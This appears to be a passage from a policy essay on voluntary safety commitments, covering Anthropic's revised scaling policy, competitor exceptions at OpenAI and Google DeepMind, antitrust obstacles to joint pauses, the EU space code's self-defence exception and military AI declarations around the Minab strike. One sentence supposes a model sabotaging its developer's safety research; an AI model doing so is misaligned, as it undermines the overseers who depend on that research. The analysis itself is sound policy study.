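In July 2024 Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted that companies would discard policies like Anthropic's "once they become inconvenient", as Gallagher recounts. After the revision, commenters on Karnofsky's post argued that a company has not committed to pausing if it can change the commitment at any time. One recalled Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Another wrote that people had relied on the promise when making career decisions.

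Karnofsky replied that he had seen few specifics about who promised what. Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy, including if rivals did not follow similar rules. But he accepted that the company was responsible for the impression that it could not change its commitments.

The right to revise weakened deterrence. If a safeguard was going to be late, Anthropic could avoid a breach by changing the requirement before it applied, and would then face criticism for changing a policy instead of for breaking one. Karnofsky himself does not believe that any frontier company would pause for a significant time because of such a policy. If he is right, the threat to pause was never very credible.

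Anthropic had loosened smaller requirements before. In 2024 it disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and it extended the interval to six months. In May 2025, the month it activated its stricter protections, it excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers its security standard had to stop. Anthropic argued that longer intervals allowed better tests and that the excluded threats did not justify the stronger standard. Those reasons may be sound, but requirements do little to constrain a company if they change around the time they become difficult to meet.

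The old policy still seems to have changed some of Anthropic's behaviour. Karnofsky credits it with stronger defences against "jailbreaks", prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safeguards. Blocking jailbreaks related to chemical and biological weapons took work from teams across the company, and he believes the public goal led those teams to prioritise it. A commenter replied that about ten hours of effort could still defeat any model's defences, but admitted having spent only about five hours on the question.

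Karnofsky has a stake in the matter, but his account fits the record of the chemical industry's code. A public promise pushed Anthropic towards a difficult goal that it could reach with tolerable sacrifices. Anthropic changed the promise when keeping it might have meant halting development.

Some critics see value in Anthropic's candour. Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the company is "basically giving up on hard commitments", but would rather it broke them openly now than silently later (*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*). Karnofsky expects more honest risk reports now that an alarming conclusion no longer triggers a self-imposed halt. Chris Painter, the director of METR, welcomed the reports but warned of a "frog-boiling" effect, in which a company without a fixed limit could justify one small increase in risk after another (Engadget, *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge*).

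A weaker promise is better than one that leads a company to misjudge its own models. But Anthropic could also have reduced the pressure to misjudge them by letting an outside body decide whether a model had crossed a threshold. Karnofsky considers outside review promising but experimental, and says suitable reviewers without conflicts of interest are hard to find. The policy therefore requires outside review only when a report covers a highly capable model and omits important information, or when the trust asks for it.

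### The clauses at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI adopted a competitor exception ten months before Anthropic's revision, in the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework. It applies when another developer produces a system with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then lower its own requirements for that kind of capability, provided that it:

- rigorously confirms what the rival has done
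- judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- publicly acknowledges the change
- keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and shares information to support that claim

If OpenAI does not know what its rivals are doing, its normal requirements still apply, whereas Anthropic has no duty to delay under the same uncertainty. OpenAI's clause is therefore stricter as written. But OpenAI decides for itself whether it has met the conditions, and its dispute with the Midas Project over GPT-5.3-Codex showed how much can depend on a company's reading of its own framework.

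Google DeepMind's clause was looser. The February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework treated some protections as recommendations for the whole industry, because they would benefit society much less if only one company adopted them. Google's adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones. The passage did not specify how many had to, or require Google to announce that it was withholding a safeguard for this reason.

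In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence gathered up to 3 June. One reviewer noted that OpenAI's framework "leaves room for adjustments" based on competitors' behaviour, and that Google DeepMind had in effect voided the pause commitments in its earlier versions. The panel wanted companies to treat a pause as a duty, whatever their competitors did.

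One reviewer blamed Anthropic's retreat for undermining safety frameworks "across the board", yet Anthropic still came first overall with a C+, and first for its safety framework with a B-. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received an overall C. Anthropic's detailed framework and relative openness outweighed the broken promise in the grades, so its reputation suffered only limited damage even among demanding judges. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long campaigned on catastrophic AI risk and that several panel members share its concerns. The grades are informed opinions, but Anthropic's own texts clearly show the changes to its promises.

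### How one departure releases everyone

Suppose three fictional companies, A, B and C, each receive 1,000 requests a month for help with a dangerous weapon. Each has promised to block 99% of them, with an exception that allows it to lower its safeguards to match its least careful rival. C then breaks its promise and blocks only 60%.

| | A blocks | B blocks | C blocks | Dangerous requests answered each month |
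|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone keeps the promise | 99% | 99% | 99% | 30 |
| C breaks it alone | 99% | 99% | 60% | 420 |
| A and B match C | 60% | 60% | 60% | 1,200 |

C's breach adds 390 dangerous answers, and the exception then lets A and B add another 780 without breaking any rule. The chance that an exception excuses a breach (e in the deterrence condition) has risen to one for both A and B.

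Safeguards can also stay weak after the original cause is gone. If C returns to blocking 99%, A and B may each stay at 60% because the other is still there, and neither has to improve first. A false rumour could have the same effect. If B lowered its safeguards because it wrongly believed that C had done so, A and C could then follow B, although nobody had deliberately broken the rules.

The exception has a reasonable defence, however. If people seeking weapons can easily switch companies, all 3,000 requests will go to C once it becomes the easiest to exploit. C will answer 1,200 of them whatever A and B do, so their stricter safeguards achieve nothing. That argument is much weaker for accidents inside a company, such as a model that sabotages its developer's safety research. Each careless company adds its own danger, so caution at A still reduces the total.

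The threat of being matched might also stop C from cheating, since C would gain little if A and B followed at once. But the threat works only if A and B notice quickly, and it gives C no reason to hold back if C is already behind and sees their caution as its best chance to catch up.

Conditions on the exception can limit the harm:

- **Proof.** If B had to show an independent body that C had lowered its safeguards, a rumour could not start the slide. Proof does not help when C really has lowered them.
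- **Public notice.** An announcement lets customers and governments respond, and lets C dispute the claim. It also tells A that it may now relax its safeguards, so notice alone could speed up the decline.
- **A fixed floor.** If A and B could never block less than 90%, the companies would answer 600 dangerous requests instead of 1,200. A rule that A and B need only do better than C is far weaker. They could block 61%, for a total of 1,180, and go lower whenever C did.
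- **A duty to return.** A and B should have to restore their safeguards once C does, or after a set period unless they prove their case again.

OpenAI's condition about overall risk would also help if the company applied it honestly. A and B could then follow C only if dangerous users had moved to C, so that A's and B's safeguards no longer prevented harm.

| Framework | Public notice | Proof | Fixed floor |
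|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Yes, in a risk report, if a comparison with rivals helps to justify going ahead | Needed to trigger a duty to delay, not to escape one | Yes for existing protections against chemical and biological weapons, though Anthropic can revise the policy |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Yes | Yes, but OpenAI judges it | No, only a level above the rival's |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |

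In 2023, METR proposed a more demanding form of notice, in a passage that Karnofsky quotes. A company would first have to exhaust other ways of preventing the danger, including intensive lobbying for regulation. It would then have to tell its employees, board and government that it was using the exception and that its own work was no longer safe. Karnofsky, who helped METR develop the idea of these policies, now thinks such an announcement would cause little alarm and lead other companies to conclude that they could drop their commitments too. He may be right about the public reaction, but few executives would want to sign that statement, and this could deter them from using the exception.

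### Why companies cannot simply agree to hold back

The obvious solution is for the companies to agree to wait together, if each would wait as long as the others did. By June 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive had said he would support a pause. The Future of Life Institute notes that these offers depended on well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopping at the same time on verifiable terms. No company offered to go first, and the proposals did not define what would start or end a pause.

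American antitrust law makes such an agreement risky. Competitors who agree to limit what they sell often break the law, and a joint delay in releasing models could look like such a limit. Good intentions may not protect the companies. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional body defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe engineering. The Supreme Court rejected that defence. Both the government and customers can sue, and customers who win can recover three times their losses.

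On 18 September 2026 chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. The Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) that the subscribers treated public support for a slowdown by the companies' leaders as evidence of an unlawful agreement. Public statements are not enough to prove an agreement, and each company may lawfully slow down on its own. But the suit gives lawyers a reason to discourage executives from making conditional promises such as "we will stop if you do".

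Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for talks about safety. OpenAI's Sam Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. Both positions are partly right, because companies can improve their own safeguards without a waiver but would take a legal risk by agreeing to a joint delay. For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts about a formal exemption. Most opposed one but welcomed guidance from regulators.

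Their caution is reasonable, since an exemption could also protect an agreement that mainly kept new competitors out. Regulators can issue guidance on what they would tolerate, but that does not stop a subscriber from suing. A narrow law could protect specific agreements, such as those on a shared safety test or a maximum delay, while requiring the companies to publish the terms and let a regulator end the agreements.

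A waiver would allow companies to agree but not require them to. Karnofsky doubts that a lack of coordination is the main obstacle, because he thinks some companies close behind the leaders would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity. American law also cannot make a Chinese or French developer join.

For now, the safest legal course is for a company to act alone, which Anthropic had said it could not promise to do. Yet on 30 November 2026, Amodei announced in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). In the essay, he also proposed principles for legislation. *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the company had already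 planned a policy framework on the pace of AI research.

The pause supports Karnofsky's claim that a company can hold back without having committed to do so in advance. It is also a smaller step than Anthropic once promised, because the old policy covered training as well as deployment. A company that pauses only general release can keep building stronger models and using them itself.

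## The self-defence exception: the proposed code of conduct for outer space

Governments can excuse a broken promise by claiming self-defence, much as an AI company can by pointing to a rival. Between 2008 and 2014, the European Union drafted a non-binding code of conduct for outer space under which states were not to destroy satellites except in self-defence. The code gave nobody the authority to decide whether a state had used this exception honestly.

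### Why Europe proposed a code

In January 2007 China destroyed one of its own ageing weather satellites with a ground-launched missile. By 2008 the fragments made up more than a quarter of the catalogued objects in low Earth orbit, where most satellites fly at heights of up to about 1,000 km. Beard quotes Nicholas Johnson, NASA's chief scientist for orbital debris, who called the break-up by far the worst of the space age and expected many pieces to stay in orbit for 100 years or more. Even a small fragment moves fast enough to wreck a spacecraft, whoever owns it.

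The test went against soft law that China had already accepted. In 2002 a committee of national space agencies, including China's, issued guidelines advising states to avoid intentionally destroying spacecraft. The guidelines, which many countries wrote into their own regulations, worked well for routine matters but did not stop a military test. No treaty prohibited the test, and states had not concluded a new binding treaty on space since 1979.

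The EU proposed its voluntary code in December 2008. Meyer (2014), in *The Diplomacy of Space Security*, suggests that China's test and a 2008 American strike on a satellite may help explain the timing.

The self-defence exception to the rule on destroying satellites was added later. Rohrer (2013) compares the first two drafts in *Deciphering and Defending the European Union's Non-Binding Code of Conduct*, and Beard describes the later changes.

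| Draft | When a state could destroy a satellite | Other change concerning defence |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | For safety or to reduce debris | |
| 2010 | For safety, to reduce debris or in self-defence | Asked for "due consideration" of states' legitimate defence interests |
| 2013 and 2014 | The 2014 text kept all three exceptions | Dropped the clause on defence interests, which many states found too subjective |

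The EU had trouble settling the text. In a lecture on the code, Marchisio (2012), an Italian professor of international law, described the June 2012 version as only an internal working document.

In July 2015, 109 states met in New York to discuss the code and left without a timetable for finishing it. Brazil, China, India, Russia and South Africa preferred binding rules. Many governments also resented that the EU had involved only one outsider, the United States, in writing the early drafts. The chair concluded that the option with most support was to negotiate within the United Nations under a General Assembly mandate, which meant the EU would no longer run the process. The EU's web page for the text, EEAS's *EU proposal for an international Space Code of Conduct, Draft* (2014), now carries an archive notice.

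### The rule and its three exceptions

The last version is EEAS's *Draft International Code of Conduct for Outer Space Activities* (2014), published by the EU's diplomatic service. Under it, states would avoid "any action which brings about, directly or indirectly, damage, or destruction, of space objects" unless they could justify the action by:

- "imperative safety considerations", particularly a risk to human life or health
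- the aim of creating less space debris
- the UN Charter, including the right of individual or collective self-defence

A state relying on one of these exceptions would still have had to create as little debris as practicable. The rule covered a state's own satellites as well as those of others, so it would have applied to a test like China's.

The code did not appoint anyone to rule on suspected breaches. A state that might be directly affected by one could ask for consultations to seek a solution acceptable to all parties. Subscribing states could also send experts to study an incident, but only by consensus and with the endorsement of the states involved, so an accused state could prevent an inquiry by objecting. The experts would have to rely on information that states volunteered, and their findings would be advisory.

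The code asked states to give advance notice of launches and risky manoeuvres, but for the destruction of a satellite it asked only for a report afterwards.

### Four destroyed satellites

The code never took effect, so none of the four states below broke it. Applying the 2014 text to their actions is still a useful test of the exceptions.

| Destruction | Best available plea | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
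| China, 2007 | Self-defence, as preparation for a possible attack | Nobody had attacked China, and the debris was long-lived |
| United States, 2008 | Safety, because the satellite's contents were potentially hazardous | Outsiders would have struggled to check the danger, and the strike also demonstrated a weapon |
| India, 2019 | Self-defence, if India defended it as a weapons test | A test does not respond to an attack |
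| Russia, 2021 | Self-defence, if Russia defended it as a weapons test | A test does not respond to an attack |

Rohrer presents the Chinese test as a response to the American space policy of 2006, which threatened to deny adversaries the use of space if they used it against American interests. That policy would not have justified the test as self-defence, because it was not an armed attack. Under the UN Charter, as Rohrer describes it, a state may act in self-defence when it suffers an armed attack, and its response must be necessary and proportionate.

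The United States had the strongest case. It shot down a failing spy satellite, and NASA and the Pentagon planned the strike so that the debris would burn up in the atmosphere. Most of the debris was gone within an hour and the rest within about a year, so the strike seems to have met the code's condition on debris. Whether the danger was serious enough to justify the strike is harder to judge, because the satellite was secret and the United States controlled most of the evidence.

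To use either of the other two exceptions, India or Russia would have had to show that its target endangered people, or that leaving it in orbit would have created more debris than destroying it. India's position would also have been awkward because the head of its space agency had called China's test "unethical" over the debris, while maintaining that India could destroy satellites too.

Each of the four states would have decided for itself whether its claim of self-defence was valid. Other governments could have objected publicly, and the UN Security Council could have discussed the matter, but China, Russia and the United States can each veto the Council's resolutions. India has no veto there, though it could have blocked a consensus under the code. Without an outside judge, e in the deterrence condition could have come close to 1.

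Public anger may have had some effect without any of these mechanisms. According to Beard, the outrage over the 2007 test surprised the Chinese government. Its tests in 2010 and 2013 used targets that never entered orbit, so they left no long-lived debris. Those tests would also have complied with the code's rule, which protected only objects launched into orbit or beyond, so China could have kept improving the weapon without destroying another satellite.

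Beard wrote in 2017 that China, Russia and the United States appeared to have little interest in further destructive tests. Russia conducted one in 2021, which suggests that this restraint was less secure than it looked.

### Why a code alone does not identify violators

American officials argued that countries breaking a space code could expect others to isolate them as "rogue actors". That threat depends on detection. A missile fired from the ground is fairly easy to trace, since its engines are visible during launch and the collision leaves debris, but other attacks are much harder.

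Jamming drowns out the radio signals between a satellite and the ground. It can leave the satellite undamaged, so an operator who loses a signal must rule out a fault or accidental interference and then find the transmitter. Finding it is sometimes possible. Beard cites an American defence official who named Libya and Iran as having disrupted satellite broadcasts by the BBC and others.

A laser can temporarily blind a satellite's sensors. The beam may be invisible and leaves no fragments, which makes denial easier. But Rohrer notes that anyone who detects the beam can trace it back towards its source, and that a large laser on the ground is hard to hide.

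Rohrer considers cyber attacks the hardest to attribute. An attacker can work through innocent people's computers, and most investigations trace the attack no further. Even when investigators find the culprit, governments may disagree about whether interfering with software amounts to an armed attack.

One satellite can also manoeuvre into another's path. If the two collide, other states may not know whether it was an attack or an accident. Public records are of limited help, because states commonly move satellites to different orbits after registering them with the UN.

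Suspicion can also fall on a state that has done nothing. In 2012 Russian officials suggested that American radar in Alaska might have disabled a Russian Mars probe. An accusation like that can damage relations even if nobody proves it.

The code would have done little about these problems. States would have shared information about their space policies once a year, "where available and appropriate", and nobody would have checked whether it was complete. Identifying an attacker takes tracking equipment and intelligence that few states have, and some of those states don't want to reveal what they have.

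Poor attribution also makes the self-defence exception more dangerous. Suppose a state mistakes a malfunction for an attack and destroys a satellite belonging to the supposed attacker. It may believe that it acted in self-defence, while the other state sees an unprovoked attack. Both may be unwilling to publish the intelligence that could settle the dispute. A paper for the UN's space committee (UNOOSA, 2015) called for a joint examination of when states may act in self-defence in space and how far that right extends.

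### Vague terms and the appearance of agreement

Beard, a law professor and former Pentagon lawyer, thinks the code would have made space less secure. His main example is that the draft did not define the "harmful interference" that states were meant to avoid. The term could cover anything from disabling a satellite to disturbing its signal for a few minutes, and the draft did not distinguish between military and civilian activities.

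Vague treaties also cause disputes, but the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties contains rules for interpreting them. Non-binding texts have no equivalent. A state accused of harmful interference could therefore choose whichever meaning suited it, while a nervous rival could choose a much stricter one. Beard fears that both would feel cheated.

Beard argues that a state needs firmer assurance than a code can offer before it gives up a weapon, because it may put itself in serious danger if its rival secretly keeps one. A treaty binds later governments as well as the one that signed it, while a code may last only as long as the government that endorsed it. Winning a legislature's approval for a treaty also shows that a government is serious.

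The code could also constrain democracies more than authoritarian states, even though it is non-binding. Legislators, journalists and campaigners in a democracy could use it to challenge a military programme, whereas an authoritarian government could sign it and develop weapons in secret with much less scrutiny at home.

American politics gave Beard further reason to doubt the commitment. In January 2012 the secretary of state, Hillary Clinton, supported work on an international code but ruled out any version that "in any way constrains" American national security activities in space. Congress then required the president to certify that any such agreement would not be legally binding or provide a basis for limiting American activities in space. With those reservations, the United States could have endorsed the code while keeping a far broader exception than its text allowed.

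Beard's deeper worry is that states would assume they understood the rules in the same way because they had accepted the same document. Diplomats can agree on a vague phrase because each side expects to interpret it differently, which postpones the argument until a crisis. A code that appears to succeed may also reduce the pressure for something better. In late 2014 the American government told a senator that it had no plans to propose a moratorium on debris-producing tests because it was putting its diplomatic effort into the code.

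These objections apply most strongly to jamming and other interference. The rule against destroying satellites was much clearer, and its problem was the lack of a judge. Beard also compares the code with a binding agreement that states had shown little sign of reaching. The main alternative, a treaty proposed by Russia and China, would have banned weapons placed in space but not ground-based missiles like the one China had used in 2007. The United States rejected it partly for that reason and partly because it had no verification system.

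### The hope that practice becomes law

Rohrer defends the code as one step towards firmer rules. He hopes states might follow it long enough to create customary international law. A practice becomes customary law when states follow it widely and consistently, and do so because they believe the law requires it. Unlike a treaty, customary law can bind states that never signed anything.

Non-binding texts have shaped binding law before. When the UN adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948, the American representative, Eleanor Roosevelt, emphasised that it was not a statement of legal obligation. In 1980 an American court nevertheless relied on it when ruling that customary law prohibited torture. In space law, the principle that no state may claim sovereignty over outer space appeared in a UN resolution in 1961 and became part of the Outer Space Treaty six years later.

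The code could also build on existing restraint. After an American test in 1985, neither the United States nor the Soviet Union conducted another destructive test for two decades. Rohrer adds that no state had ever attacked another's satellite with a missile designed to destroy it on impact.

But restraint becomes customary law only when states regard it as a legal duty, and the response to China's anti-satellite test suggests that they did not. Many governments protested, but only Japan called the test illegal. Rohrer accepts that no binding custom had formed. India destroyed a satellite in 2019 and Russia did so in 2021, which makes the practice look even less settled.

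Beard doubts that the code could have produced a useful custom. He cites a 1969 judgment in which the International Court of Justice held that unresolved disputes about a rule's meaning cast doubt on whether it can become general law. This is a serious problem for a rule against "harmful interference", but less so for one against blowing up satellites. Even a successful custom would probably have kept the code's exceptions, so states would still have disagreed about what counted as self-defence.

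Rohrer thinks a code could serve as a reference point for treaties or for continued voluntary practice. He does not claim that it would be enough, and he admits that it would not remove any of the debris already in orbit.

### Does the exception empty the rule?

Some critics feared that the self-defence clause would permit too much, and others that it would permit too little. Beard reports that some states saw it as a "back door" to legitimising weapons in space, and officials from Brazil and other South American countries feared that governments would use it to disguise an arms race as defence. John Bolton, a former American ambassador to the UN, and the law professor John Yoo predicted instead that America's enemies would read the clause narrowly, so that the United States could respond only to attacks across a border.

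The self-defence exception would have left the code's rule against destroying satellites with little effect in wartime but most of its effect in peacetime. The UN Charter already prohibits an attack on another state's satellite unless the attacker has a justification such as self-defence. The code would have excused the same attacks, so in wartime it would have added little except a duty to limit debris. In peacetime, it would have asked states not to destroy their own satellites in tests, which no treaty prohibited. Self-defence does not cover such tests on any ordinary reading, so the exception would not have weakened this request unless states could stretch it without being challenged.

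Supporters of the clause also claim that no major power would sign a code without it. There is good evidence that governments care about the right to self-defence. Beard calls an explicit guarantee essential for the United States. Russia and China, which withheld support from the code, preserved the right in their own draft treaty. A model code from the Stimson Center, an American research institute, lists self-defence among the rights of space-faring states.

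None of this shows that the code needed a self-defence exception in the rule on destroying satellites itself. The UN Charter overrides conflicting treaties, so a non-binding code could not remove a right that the Charter protects. The 2008 draft had no such exception, and adding one in 2010 did not persuade the United States to sign. The clause reassured some governments and alarmed others, although its legal effect was probably small.

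The EU could have kept the right to self-defence in the code and made it harder to abuse. The code could have required a state claiming self-defence to identify the attack, publish whatever evidence it safely could, and accept an expert review that it could not block. The experts could not have overruled the state, but an implausible claim would have done more damage to its credibility. Military powers would probably have resisted, since even a limited review could expose what their sensors can detect.

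### A narrower pledge

In 2022 the United States pledged not to conduct destructive tests of direct-ascent anti-satellite missiles, which fly straight to their target without first entering orbit. The pledge is not legally binding either, but it avoids several of the code's problems.

| | EU draft code, 2014 | American pledge, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| What it rules out | Damaging or destroying space objects, and harmful interference | Destructive tests of one kind of missile |
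| Self-defence | An explicit exception | Little need for one, because the pledge covers tests and not use in war |
| What outsiders could detect | Missile strikes, but often not jamming, lasers or cyber attacks | The launch and the debris |
| Who decides whether a breach occurred | Nobody with authority | Nobody with authority, though the facts are easier to establish |

The pledge resembles the treaty that Beard recommended in 2017, except that he wanted binding rules for all the major space powers. He favoured a ban on destructive tests because states could define and verify it, and because destroying one large satellite can create as much debris as 70 to 80 years of ordinary, careful space activity. As a precedent, he cited the 1963 test ban, which followed a 1962 American nuclear test 400 km above the Earth that disabled seven satellites.

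The narrow wording does not cover jamming, lasers, cyber attacks or satellites that ram other satellites. Even a text that lists no exceptions can allow them through its definitions. The word "tests", for example, leaves some room for a government to argue that a strike like the American one in 2008 is a safety measure rather than a test.

The United States also gave up relatively little. It uses space more than any other country, so it has the most to lose from debris. It already knew that its missiles could hit a satellite, and Rohrer reports that it preferred lasers and similar weapons to missiles that destroy their targets by impact. Beard dates its last debris-producing test to 1985 because he does not count the 2008 strike as a test.

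If the United States conducted no destructive tests, that would therefore be weak evidence that the pledge restrains anyone. The pledge would be harder to keep for a state that had never destroyed a satellite and wanted to prove that it could.

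## Government pledges on military AI and human control

Governments have endorsed several non-binding texts on military AI since 2023, and in 2026 some of their leaders made broader promises to keep AI under human control. Compliance is harder to check than it is for a pledge not to conduct anti-satellite tests, which leave debris that other countries can track. Software that helps an officer choose a target leaves no such trace, and armed forces have good reasons to keep it secret.

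### What the main texts ask for

The United States presented its Political Declaration on military AI in February 2023 and issued the final version that November. Steene and Jenks (2023), in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, reprint it with a commentary. Shawn Steene, a Pentagon adviser on autonomous weapons, helped to develop the text. It contains ten measures, under which states should, among other things:

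- take steps, such as legal reviews, to ensure that their forces use AI lawfully
- have senior officials oversee the development and deployment of systems whose failure would be especially serious
- train users to understand a system's limits and to avoid automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine too readily
- give each system explicit, well-defined uses and test it rigorously for them
- be able to detect unintended behaviour and respond, for example by switching the system off

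These measures cover far more than weapons, including, according to Steene and Jenks, software that supports commanders' decisions, analyses intelligence or runs a payroll. But the declaration does not forbid any particular weapon or use of AI, though an earlier version came closer to doing so. In February, a senior American official said that signatories would agree to involve humans in any potential use of nuclear weapons, according to Defense One (2023), but the ten measures of November do not include this promise.

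The Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). At the first, in The Hague in February 2023, governments endorsed a 25-point Call to Action. Courthouse News reports that the document called on countries to ensure that humans "remain responsible and accountable" for decisions involving military AI. It also called for human oversight, "bearing in mind" people's limited time and capacities. That qualification could excuse very limited oversight, since armed forces adopt AI largely to make decisions faster than people can.

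The second REAIM summit, in Seoul in September 2024, produced a Blueprint for Action. *Advancing governance at the nexus* (2025), from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), counts a REAIM action plan among the few government initiatives that directly address AI in nuclear forces.

The third REAIM summit, held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, produced *Pathways to Action*, which is more practical than the Call to Action. The document invites states to keep audit trails, set up incident reporting, clarify chains of command and consider procedures for reviewing operations afterwards. It also says that software that advises commanders should support human judgement and not replace it, though how much human involvement is appropriate depends on the context. It does not mention nuclear weapons.

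The A Coruña Declaration also attracted less support than its predecessors. Only 35 of the 85 countries at the summit signed it, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*. The list of signatories in *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), published by Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, has since grown to 45. RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026) notes that it was the first REAIM text to lack the support of both the United States and China. The count below for the Political Declaration comes from Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024).

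| Text | Endorsing states | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political Declaration, 2023 | 54 by March 2024 | Yes | No |
| REAIM Call to Action, 2023 | More than 50 | Yes | Yes |
| REAIM Blueprint for Action, 2024 | More than 60 | Yes | No |
| REAIM Pathways to Action, 2026 | 35 at the summit, 45 later | No | No |

A state may support the principle of human control without accepting the rest of a declaration. China declined to sign at the 2026 summit, but the head of its delegation called for weapons to remain under human control at all times, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*.

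Experts have also tried to find common ground without their governments. The Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a conflict mediation organisation, brought together Chinese, American, European and Latin American academics and former officials for two years to draft limits on weapons and related systems that rely heavily on AI. According to the resulting *Code of conduct on artificial intelligence in military systems*, they wanted to set aside public positions and find limits before such systems became too common to restrict. The code is a proposal by individuals, so a state cannot break it unless it has first endorsed it.

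### Why secrecy matters more than self-defence

Steene and Jenks list preserving the right to self-defence among the declaration's goals, although neither its ten measures nor *Pathways to Action* mentions it. In the draft space code, a self-defence clause excused an act that the code otherwise ruled out. The military AI texts rule out very little, so such a clause would have less to excuse. A country under attack could plead urgency for skipping a test, but self-defence would not excuse a failure to train its operators in peacetime.

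Secrecy is a bigger problem. States that endorse the Political Declaration promise to release "appropriate information" about how they carry it out, and each state decides what is appropriate. The declaration requires a system's data sources, methods and documentation to be open to audit, but only by the state's own "relevant defense personnel". Steene and Jenks confirm that it does not require states to give access to anyone outside the defence establishment. Under *Pathways to Action*, states would share information about their policies and legal reviews only "where consistent with national security", and the same condition applies to visits.

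Neither text exempts secret programmes, so the promises on training and testing should apply to them too. But a government can keep its promise to release information without revealing that a programme exists. Secrecy therefore weakens deterrence mainly by lowering p, the chance of detection, rather than by giving governments an excuse to break their promises.

Inspectors would struggle to check military AI even without secrecy. CIGI's *International Norms Development and AI in the Military Domain* (2024) points out that a weapon with AI can look the same as one without it, and that its operators can switch the AI off for an inspection or install new software afterwards. It is also hard to tell how much an AI recommendation influenced a commander's decision. The paper, by Tim Sweijs and Sofia Romansky, concludes that states can easily promise to follow international law, but that the promise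 is hard to verify or enforce because they have not agreed on practical criteria or red lines.

Sweijs and Romansky think secrecy can be overcome, citing an exercise in which Britain and Norway worked out how to verify the dismantling of a mock nuclear weapon. A warhead is a physical object that inspectors can count and track, but to verify a promise about training or human judgement, they would need records of what people knew and did.

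### What outsiders could learn about the Minab strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) gives a death toll of at least 168, citing UN and Iranian officials. A UN fact-finding mission later counted 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Bloomberg, whose account of an internal Pentagon investigation is the source of much of what is publicly known, reported that the strike killed 123 children.

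The school stood on land that was once part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guard compound. A wall had separated it from the compound since at least 2016, and the school had its own website. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (2026) cites Bloomberg's report that an American analyst noticed changes at the site as early as 2019, but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. That database still listed the site as a military facility.

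The American military was using the Maven Smart System, made by the data company Palantir. Maven combines satellite images, drone video and other intelligence, identifies possible targets and recommends weapons. Military Times reports that Maven used Anthropic's Claude model to rank targets by importance and draft legal justifications for strikes. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

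EconoTimes cites a Bloomberg report that Maven recommended the school site as a target, but Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command, said that humans kept the final authority over what to strike. Former military officials told Semafor that people were to blame, because they had supplied Maven with stale data.

Bloomberg's account is compatible with that view but also includes criticism of how people used the software. According to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, officials said some Central Command staff relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag outdated intelligence. They also said the order for an overwhelming opening attack had left less time to check targets, and they pointed to cuts in staff who worked on protecting civilians.

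Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. It has since built tools to look for inconsistencies human reviewers may have missed.

In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision but that he did not know what role, if any, the company's model, Claude, had played in the strike (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...*, 2026). If the company that built the model did not know, other governments had little chance of finding out.

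The Pentagon said in March that it was investigating. More than 120 Democrats in the House of Representatives asked whether the military had used AI to identify the school as a target and whether a person had verified it, and 46 Democratic senators sent a similar request. By 26 November, nearly nine months after the strike, the Pentagon had still not released its findings, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026).

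The United States had not endorsed *Pathways to Action*, so the Political Declaration is the fairest standard to apply. Several reported facts suggest possible breaches, but none proves one.

| Promise in the declaration | What journalists have reported | What outsiders would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Train users to avoid automation bias | Some staff relied too heavily on Maven | Training records and the instructions staff received |
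| Give each system well-defined uses | Staff expected Maven to catch stale intelligence, which Palantir says was not its job | The Pentagon's list of approved uses |
| Test systems rigorously | Defense Department data show that Maven identifies objects correctly about 60% of the time | The test results and the standard that Maven had to meet |
| Ensure that staff take appropriate care | A warning from 2019 never reached the targeting database | A record of who checked the target, when, and against what |

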